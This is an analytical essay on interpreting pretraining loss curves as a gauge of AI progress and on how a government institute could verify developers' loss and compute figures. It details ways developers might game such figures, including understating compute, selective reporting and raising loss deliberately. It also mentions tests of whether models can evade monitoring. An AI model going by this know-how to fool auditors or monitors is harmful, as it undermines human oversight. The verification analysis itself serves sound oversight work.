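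Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it unclear how long post-training can keep improving models without a better base model. They nevertheless find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still better systems. If they are right, a flat loss curve might be a poor guide to AI progress for years. If gains from post-training soon run out, a stall in pretraining would slow overall progress after a delay. The Sonnet and o3 figures do not settle this, because they show how much post-training added to particular base models but not where the gains would have ended.

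### When loss falls but scores do not speed up

A falling loss curve can also be misleading. OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A company can raise its scores by improving this use of tokens while its base models hardly change, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The researchers think the balance between progress from base models and progress from token use has shifted over time at OpenAI. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

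The index could also be misleading. *General capability*, a forum post on how to measure AI progress, compares ECI to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 on an IQ scale is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and modelling assumptions likewise determine the spacing of ECI scores. A steady line on the index could thus hide a real acceleration, or the index's faster rise since 2024 could be partly an artefact of measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Because the index and loss are both partial measures, an institute can't treat the index as the true rate of progress and loss as a flawed estimate of it.

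### Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Pachocki accepts that loss misses advances outside pretraining but argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki admits not knowing what capabilities to expect at losses of about 0.70 and says developers may not be testing for them today. This is an argument for watching loss, since benchmarks can only detect abilities that somebody has thought to test.

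Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The two positions are compatible, since lower loss may reliably bring something new even if nobody can predict what it will be. But Yudkowsky's point weakens the evidence for Pachocki's. OpenAI linked a loss of about 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics only afterwards, and the model had also been through post-training.

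Researchers have had some success in predicting scores on existing tests, but it is difficult, partly because many benchmarks are multiple-choice, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) explain. Loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct text, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.03 and 0.04. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong where the smaller model got it right.

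To predict a model's test score, researchers usually predict a loss-like measure from model size and data, then convert that measure into a score. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from small models. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight tasks. The average error on the other four was 6.9 points, and scores on those tasks varied a good deal even between copies of the same model saved close together in training.

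Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors from the two stages compound. They went straight from compute to scores with the formula

−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right (adjusted for lucky guesses), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Unlike the scaling law for loss, it has no floor, because a perfect score is possible in principle.

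The formula gives an S-shaped curve. With an invented α of 0.2 and a model that starts at 5%, successive tenfold increases in compute give scores of 15, 30, 47, 62 and 74%. The gains grow from 10 points to 17 and then shrink to 12, although the same formula applies throughout. Progress on a benchmark can therefore appear to speed up or slow down without any change in how well scaling works.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics. These were pretrained models with at most 17 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about products that have been through months of reinforcement learning.

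The researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which is the most important detail for Pachocki's argument. Excluding the other runs is sensible because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the method can't extrapolate performance on a task that none of the small models can do at all.

Krajewski and colleagues also review a dispute about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Some earlier work attributes the jumps to scoring that gives no credit unless an answer is completely right. Other work finds real thresholds, where performance begins to improve only after loss falls below a certain level. Real thresholds would support Pachocki, but researchers could locate each one only after some model had crossed it. An institute that saw a company's loss approaching 0.70 would have a reason to test more widely but would not know which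 abilities to test for.

### Comparing losses between developers

The lowest losses the two companies have published are 0.225 for an internal Anthropic model and 0.732 for an internal OpenAI model, according to 机器之心. These figures do not show that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well, because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token.

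Suppose two developers measure loss on the same file of 1,000 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters of English or code. Developer A's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and Developer B's into 400:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Total penalty (tokens × loss) | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte (total ÷ 1,000) | 0.200 | 0.208 |
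| Bits per byte (loss per byte ÷ 0.693) | 0.289 | 0.300 |

Developer B's loss per token is 35% lower, but its model is slightly worse at predicting the file. Loss per byte ranks the two models correctly because the file has the same number of bytes for both.

The last row gives the same result in the compression units that *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses. Developer A could store the 8,000-bit file in about 289 bits and Developer B in about 300.

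Tokenizers alone probably do not explain the gap between 0.225 and 0.732, because Anthropic's would have to split the same code into more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI's. Each company measured loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, and one codebase may be more predictable than the other.

To compare loss levels, the developers would have to measure loss per byte on the same text and give their models the same amount of preceding text, since a longer context makes prediction easier. Davidmanheim writes that several OpenAI employees replied to the criticism on the day of Pachocki's post, saying that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A testing institute would be a natural choice for this.

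Even loss per byte is comparable only between models trained to predict the next token. If a developer switches to another objective, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in masked words, its loss may rise for reasons unrelated to the finished model's capability. A developer can also raise its loss this way deliberately, which the institute's checks need to address.

### What to request alongside the loss

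机器之心 reports that Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are meant for deciding how fast development should go. An institute could use fewer measures to judge whether a flat loss curve reflects a slowdown in AI.

The institute would need to know how much compute was used for post-training, separately from pretraining. The closest thing to a public figure for total compute came on the day of Kaplan's article, when Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less. This is only an upper bound, and it does not show how much went into reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that large amounts of compute also go into experiments and generating synthetic training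 data. A company could hold its pretraining runs at the same size for two years while multiplying the compute it uses for everything else, and the institute would see only flat pretraining compute and flat loss.

It would also need capability scores for each finished model at several fixed limits on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, some of the recent gains come from models making better use of long answers, and a single score at the most favourable setting would not separate those gains from improvements in the base model. Companies would also have to use matching settings. Anthropic's comparison used the best internal configuration for Claude but public configurations for OpenAI's models, so a gap of a few points between their scores means little.

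The institute should ask which finished models came from the same pretraining run, because flat pretraining loss across those models is not evidence that progress has stalled.

These figures would narrow down what a flat loss curve means:

| Capability scores at a fixed output limit | Post-training compute | Most likely reading of a flat loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising quickly | Progress has moved to post-training and may slow when that compute stops growing |
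| Rising | Steady | Post-training methods are improving |
| Flat | Rising quickly | AI progress at this company may really have slowed |
| Flat | Steady | The company has not put more compute into post-training, so the data say little about what more would achieve |

If scores stayed flat while compute rose rapidly, the institute would have to check whether its benchmarks had become too easy before calling the result a slowdown. If models already answer nearly every question correctly, scores will flatten however much the models improve, and the institute would need harder tests to tell whether progress had slowed.

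The institute could also track how much capability post-training produces from a given amount of pretraining. It could use the method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which draws on several thousand evaluations to estimate the highest benchmark scores that models typically reach at each level of pretraining compute. The paper fits this upper boundary to older models and tests it on newer ones. If a company's new models kept scoring above the old boundary, its methods would still be improving, even if its pretraining compute and loss had not changed.

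## How an institute could check the figures

Every figure an institute might request would come from the developer, which also decides how to count compute and which runs to mention. The developer could make honest mistakes, for instance if two teams counted compute by different rules. It could also give accurate figures but leave out others that would change the institute's conclusions, or it could distort the figures on purpose.

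Selective reporting is probably the biggest worry, because it can mislead readers without anyone lying. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

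### Which way a developer would shade the figures

A company raising money benefits from a loss curve that shows no slowdown. In the earlier worked example, the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.789 for a model trained with 100 units of compute, but the model reaches only 0.814. The company could hide the shortfall by reporting a lower loss. It could also report the true loss but claim that the model used only 30 units, for which the law predicts 0.814. Understating compute also makes the company's training recipe look more efficient and can keep a model below a legal threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

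Confidential sharing weakens this motive because investors would not see the figures. Some of the motive remains, because a company looking for investors would benefit if a government institute said publicly that scaling was still working.

A company close to a limit on loss would have the opposite incentive, to make its loss look worse. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. If a company's model reached a loss of 0.789 but the company reported 0.814, an institute would see a slowdown that had not happened.

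According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan warns that changes to training can make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage the loss on a particular dataset. An institute that wanted accurate figures about scaling would therefore do better not to use them to enforce a loss limit.

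### Where the figures can go wrong

Leaving out failed runs is the simplest way to mislead an institute, but even careful engineers can introduce a similar bias by repeating a small run several times and keeping the best result, when they can attempt the largest run only once. If the loss varies between repeats of a small run with a standard deviation of 0.004, the best of ten will on average be about 0.006 below the typical result. A forecast fitted to such results is too optimistic, so a typical large run appears to fall short of it.

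Held-out text can leak into the training data, for example when someone copies part of a private codebase to a public website. Suppose the model in the worked example has memorised the leaked passages and predicts them with a loss of 0.1. If 3.5% of the held-out text had leaked, the model's average loss would fall from 0.814 to 0.789, which would hide the whole shortfall. Newer models have had more chances to train on leaked text, so this error tends to conceal a slowdown.

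Compute is hard to count consistently. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If a program recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and teams may differ on whether to count the extra third. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that a single operation means different things on different chips, because chips differ in numerical precision and in the basic calculations they use. The total also depends on which stages of training it includes. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates, so a total that combines pretraining and reasoning training cannot be used in a scaling law for pretraining loss.

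These disagreements have a small effect on the predicted loss. In the worked example, a third more compute lowers it by about 0.005, a fifth of the shortfall. The institute could avoid most of the problem by setting one counting rule and asking the developer to apply it to its older models too.

A developer could also deliberately raise a model's loss while keeping it capable. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test makes its average loss infinite. That would be obvious, but a subtler version might affect only one token in 400. An extra loss of 10 on each of those tokens would raise the average by 0.025, as much as the shortfall in the worked example.

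Larsen and colleagues think egregious gaming would most likely be noticed, and that competent technical auditors might detect the rest. They are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming. A company could have an honest reason to change its tokenizer in an odd way, or to train on data that happens to make its loss worse. It could also have an honest reason to measure the loss before the learning rate has fallen, when the loss is still high, and argue that pretraining ends at that point.

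### From a signature to a register of runs

An institute could choose among checks that differ greatly in cost and in how much of the company's work they expose.

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Who is responsible if the figures are false | Almost nothing | The figures |
| Register of runs | Whether the developer chose its forecasts or results afterwards | Hours of staff time per run | Research plans and failures |
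| Scoring saved models on new text | How well the models predict that text | Days of work and little computing | Token probabilities and model size |
| Reading logs at the company | The compute and history of each run, unless someone forged the logs | Weeks of expert time | Much of the training recipe |
| Chip and power records | The most compute the developer could have used | Weeks of work, with help from data centres | The size and use of its computing clusters |
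| Replaying part of the training | Whether the stated code and data produced the model | A few percent of the original compute | Code, data and intermediate models |

A signed statement carries some legal weight. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime even when the company volunteered the information. Many employees also know how a large run went, so a lie could come out. But a signed statement can still contain honest mistakes or be carefully worded to leave things out.

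Reviewers who work solely from a company's own report can find weak reasoning in it, but they cannot find a run that the company left out. METR faced this limit in an October 2026 review based only on Anthropic's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

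A register is meant to prevent developers from reporting only their favourable runs. The developer would enter every run above a certain size before starting it, with the planned compute, the training recipe and the forecast loss. Afterwards it would add the result, or its reason for stopping the run. Medical journals have required advance registration of clinical trials since 2005, because drug companies had tended to publish favourable trials and leave others unpublished.

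The developer could register a forecast before a run without revealing its plans. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the string. The developer would send the institute only the hash before the run and hand over the forecast afterwards, so that the institute could check that it produced the same hash. The institute should also number the entries, since a developer could otherwise register several forecasts and reveal only the best one. The register would still not reveal runs that the developer never entered.

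### Scoring the models again

To check the loss itself, the institute could collect prose and code that are newer than the models' training data and have never been online, then watch the developer score its saved models on them. If the developer had put a hash of each finished model in the register, the institute could confirm that nobody had substituted another model.

Scoring the text would take little computation. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP to score 10 million tokens, or one five-millionth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The main practical demand is that the developer keep its old models in working order. The developer could train on the text once it had seen it, so the institute would need new text for each generation and would have to score the older models on that text too for comparison.

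This check is much better at showing that a model predicts well than that it predicts poorly. A model can get a low loss on text it has never seen only by predicting it well. A high loss proves less, because the developer may have suppressed the model's ability to predict.

Post-training can make a finished model more capable than its loss would suggest, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed, so an institute that found such a mismatch could not conclude that a model had been suppressed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's more general point that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound".

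Larsen and colleagues suggest two better tests. Auditors could read the training code and datasets, and could give the model a short extra round of training meant to bring out abilities the company had hidden. If this training lowered the loss much more than it did in older models, the company would need to explain why. They warn, however, that some ways of raising the loss might be hard to undo with extra training.

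### Logs, chips and electricity

To check how much compute went into a model, the institute would have to look at the developer's records, because scoring the model doesn't show this. It would preferably do so at the company, so that no copies leave the building. Training logs show the number of chips in use, the loss at each step and every restart. An inspector can also estimate the training compute by counting the parameters in the saved model, multiplying them by the number of tokens in the logs, and multiplying the result by six. If the estimate is far from the claimed compute, someone has made a mistake or is hiding something.

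Chip and power records provide evidence that the training team did not write. Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which keep their own billing records. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 6 × 10^25 operations if it runs for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed. An inspector who knows only that the speed was between 30% and 50% of the maximum can still estimate the total at between about 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations.

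This calculation gives only an upper limit on compute. An inspector could use it to disprove a claim to have used more compute than the cluster could supply, but a company hiding a slowdown would claim to have used less. The company could say that half the chips were serving customers or running experiments. To detect a false claim of this kind, the inspector would need the scheduling records that show what every chip was doing. Outside estimates are no substitute for these records. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took far less compute than outsiders had assumed.

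Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their proposed treaty between the United States, China and other countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used, at first through continuing physical access, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips still needs development. Scher and colleagues believe this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their system is meant for rival states that expect each other to cheat, and it would be excessive for an institute studying a scaling curve with a developer's consent.

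### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have also looked for ways to verify a training run's history without relying on the developer's word. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they hold in memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales to prevent training on a hidden stockpile.

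Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on the second part of that scheme in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks some segments of the training run, repeats each one from the saved copy at its start and checks that it arrives at the next saved copy. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it cannot try many sets and choose a convenient one. The verifier can also test whether a saved copy predicts the data listed for that point in the transcript unusually well, as models temporarily do just after training on a text. If it does not, the developer probably did not use that data at that point.

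Replaying a sample of the segments can be enough. If a developer had invented a tenth of them, replaying 22 chosen at random would detect this about nine times out of ten. But for a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 1,000 equal segments, replaying 22 would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

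A replay may also fail to match the original run exactly even when nobody has cheated, because different chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences grow during training. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed in 2024 that they could get identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision and controlling the rounding. They tested the method on GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than today's largest models.

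A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it had followed a stated procedure without showing the data or the model. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024, and it took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. A frontier model has many thousands of times as many parameters and is trained over a very large number of steps, so such proofs are not yet an option for an institute.

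Even a perfect proof would show only that the stated code and data produced the model. A developer could still have used a training recipe designed to raise the loss, so someone would have to read the recipe to check for this.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has the closest thing to a working version of these inspections. In September 2026 it announced outside evaluators, who are to come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are to monitor the company's figures, verify its safety practices and report incidents. According to Faisal, Kaplan's December article also calls for embedded auditors to verify metrics on models that outsiders cannot use.

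The first team of independent evaluators has already started work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly but can show to evaluators. Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand.

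Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is flattering, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

To assess how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An institute checking whether a company had understated its training compute would need very similar records.

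METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Government employees would also be tempted by such offers, perhaps more so if their salaries were lower.

Access affected METR's conclusions. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its account of the acceleration study, METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

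### How much checking a slowdown needs

An institute could check most claims about a slowdown from the logs alone. For the rest, it would need a register of training runs made before they began, new scores on its own text, and a visit to check the compute. It would need all three because the scores would not verify the compute, and neither the scores nor the logs of successful runs would reveal the failed runs.

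The compute is easier to check because the scaling law is flat. To hide the shortfall of 0.025 in the worked example, the developer would have to understate its compute by a factor of more than three. An error of up to 25% in the compute estimate changes the predicted loss by only about 0.005, so fairly rough records would expose such a large understatement. They would not help detect a shortfall of 0.5%, which is smaller than the error remaining in the predicted loss.

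If the developer also faced a limit on how low its loss could go, the institute should be much slower to announce a slowdown. It would first have to read the training code and try to bring out hidden ability. A finding that scaling still worked would be safer, since the developer would have had no reason to make its loss look better.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff required. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. At that rate, a little over half a person-year per developer, covering five developers would take less than three person-years. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $800,000, or 8% of CAISI's reported $10 million budget. The British institute, with about eight times as much money, could afford it more easily, and the EU AI Office can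 appoint outside experts.

The estimate could be too high, because METR was studying a broader question than scaling, or too low, because METR did not verify how Anthropic allocated its compute and already had people who knew the field. Few people have trained a very large model, and nearly all of them work for the companies that an institute would be checking. Many own shares in those companies, which would disqualify them under Anthropic's standard for independent evaluators. An institute could probably manage with two or three such specialists, supported by statisticians and engineers, but without any of them it would have trouble telling an unusual training recipe from a dishonest one.

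## What confidentiality would protect, and the case for publishing instead

An institute that had read a company's training logs would hold figures that rival developers and foreign governments could use to catch up, and that investors and the public could use to judge the company. A company that asks for secrecy because of its rivals also gets secrecy from its shareholders and critics, so it matters how much each group could learn from the figures.

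### What outsiders could work out

Rivals have the most to gain from seeing a company's loss curves. Suppose Company A trained a model with 100 units of compute two years ago and reached a loss of 0.789, and its latest model reached the same loss on the same text with 25 units. A rival that saw both records would know that a recipe four times as efficient exists. If the rival started from an equally good recipe and has only doubled its efficiency since, it would know it had missed something that could halve the cost of its next large run. Its engineers would search harder for the improvement because they knew someone had found it, even though they would not know what it was.

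The rival could also estimate how good Company A's next model will be. Suppose Company A is building a data centre large enough for a run of 1,000 units, which planning documents or satellite photographs might reveal. If its records follow the scaling law from the earlier worked example, and the new recipe makes each unit count as four, the expected loss is:

0.60 + 0.30·(4 × 1,000)^(−0.10) ≈ 0.731

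The rival would need 2,000 units to match that. Months before Company A announced anything, the rival could decide whether to buy more chips or bring forward a release. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a competitor with the right records could make the same forecast.

A foreign government could make these estimates for its own companies. It would also learn whether American developers were ahead because they had more chips or better recipes, and therefore whether smuggling chips or stealing recipes would help its industry more.

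If loss curves were published, investors would look for gains that fell short of expectations, which would be a reason not to pay for a larger run. The public could check what companies say about the pace of progress, including denials that it is slowing, like Altman's in 2024.

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published allow only a small part of this:

| Record | Public after the two releases? | What a rival could learn |
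|---|---|---|
| Loss of finished models by date | Yes | Whether pretraining is improving |
| Compute of each model | No, apart from an upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | How efficient the recipes are |
| Small runs and forecasts | No, apart from OpenAI's for GPT-4, which gives only relative compute | The likely loss of the next large model |
| Abandoned runs | No | Which approaches to avoid |
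| Recipes | No | How to copy the improvements |

The recipes are the most valuable information, but an institute could do much of its work without them. A rival that saw only losses and compute might learn the whole 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured, but not that most of it came from data, or which data to use. An institute could therefore let a company label its recipes with code names and keep the descriptions to itself. The institute could still compare forecasts with results for runs that used the same recipe, but it would have to ask the company why a curve had moved.

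Code names offer limited protection, however. METR's November report on Anthropic included a graph of capability scores that labeled unreleased models with numbers instead of names. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and took them to be different saved versions of the same pretrained models. The scores differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay also guessed from another model's timing and high score that it belonged to Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family. These are only guesses, but a company has so few large models that a date is often enough to identify one.

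### Four claims behind a confidential channel

The argument for sharing these records in confidence needs four claims to be true:

1. The records are commercially sensitive.
2. A public body can keep them secret.
3. Companies will give a public body in confidence what they would not publish.
4. What the government does with the records justifies keeping them from the public.

Most of the evidence for the claim that this information is sensitive comes from the companies. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Pachocki writes that OpenAI thought for some time before publishing losses that would help its competitors. Mowshowitz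 agrees that publishing them was a real sacrifice for OpenAI.

But OpenAI published its curve despite that drawback. Pachocki explained that the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry outweighs it, and twelve days later Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. Losses by date are therefore sensitive, but not too sensitive to publish. Compute figures are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to do the calculations above.

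A training compute figure also becomes less sensitive over time. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, and a competitor would probably do little differently today if it knew exactly how many operations that took. The same figure for a model still in training could change a rival's plans. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify a company's refusal to disclose any compute figures, even for old models.

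### What the law protects

In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information from outside the agency that is privileged or confidential. Until 2019, many courts asked companies to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm.

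The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from customers using food stamps. The Court ruled for the shops, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary, so a careful company would get one in writing.

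Unpublished compute figures should pass this test easily. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have put on their websites would fail it, because the companies no longer treat them as private. Old figures are less certain to be protected. Since 2016, an agency withholding information has also had to foresee harm from disclosing it, unless another law forbids disclosure, and in 2022 a federal appeals court interpreted this as harm to the company's commercial interests. A newspaper requesting the compute figure for a four-year-old model could argue that disclosure would no longer cause such harm.

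The Trade Secrets Act may be such a law. Under it, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Agencies normally have to tell a company before they release its confidential information, and the company can sue to stop them. However, the Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

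Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the UK AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department. Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which someone could sue. Officials normally need not weigh the public interest when an exemption is absolute, as this one is, but here they must because a public interest in disclosure can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

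Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. Officials must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Anyone who disagrees with their decision can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. UK AISI therefore could not guarantee that a loss curve would stay confidential, though it could promise to resist requests for it.

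Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The deletion rule suits a single compliance check, but a study of scaling needs records going back years, so the AI Office would have to explain at the outset why it was keeping them.

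EU citizens and residents can still ask for the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts can review a refusal. Under Article 78, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if their countries have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

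These laws protect a company's own figures better than what an institute concludes from them. Exemption 4 and section 41 apply to information that an authority obtained from someone else. If an institute's analysts fit a scaling law and write that Company A has quadrupled its efficiency, that finding is their own work. Officials could withhold it if releasing it would reveal the underlying figures, and section 43 might cover it in Britain, but the company would have a weaker claim to control it.

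### Leaks, thefts and new jobs

A freedom-of-information exemption doesn't prevent theft. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary and others at the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

METR has held developers' secrets for years, so its precautions are a useful guide. It sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These precautions are mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but limiting who knows what also reduces the damage a disloyal employee could do.

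METR still had two notable security incidents in 2026. It reported in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems, but it believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies have breaches too, such as one in OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July during an evaluation, which dprkay also mentions. The relevant risk for a confidential channel is therefore the added risk of keeping another copy elsewhere.

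That risk is unusual because the records are so small. The loss and compute of a company's main models would fit on a sheet of paper, whereas a stolen model runs to many gigabytes and the company might notice the transfer. An institute's staff could memorise the important figures even if they read the records only at the company's offices.

Some of those people will later work for a developer. Politicians have already raised this worry about another British body, the research funding agency ARIA. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. In a House of Commons (2026) letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister what prevents ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, intentionally or otherwise. Onwurah also asked whether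 some conflicts are too serious for officials to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. Google or OpenAI could reasonably ask UK AISI both questions before sharing a loss curve. A waiting period before staff may join a developer would help, but it would also make it harder to recruit the few people with the right experience.

### Antitrust law

A developer that sends its records to a government institute avoids an antitrust risk it would face if it shared them with competitors, because it makes no agreement with those competitors and gives them no information. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have sometimes found that an exchange of sensitive information was itself such an agreement. European law can be stricter, since a company may break it just by accepting a competitor's strategic information.

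The problem returns if the institute passes the information on. If it told two developers that their average efficiency gain was threefold, a developer whose own gain was twofold would know that the other's was fourfold. With five developers, each could calculate only the average of the other four.

The US Justice Department used to treat surveys of competitors as safe under antitrust law if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any published statistic. The department withdrew this guidance in 2023, but the conditions still make sense. An institute might struggle to find five companies that train models at the largest scale, and one of them could easily use more than a quarter of the compute.

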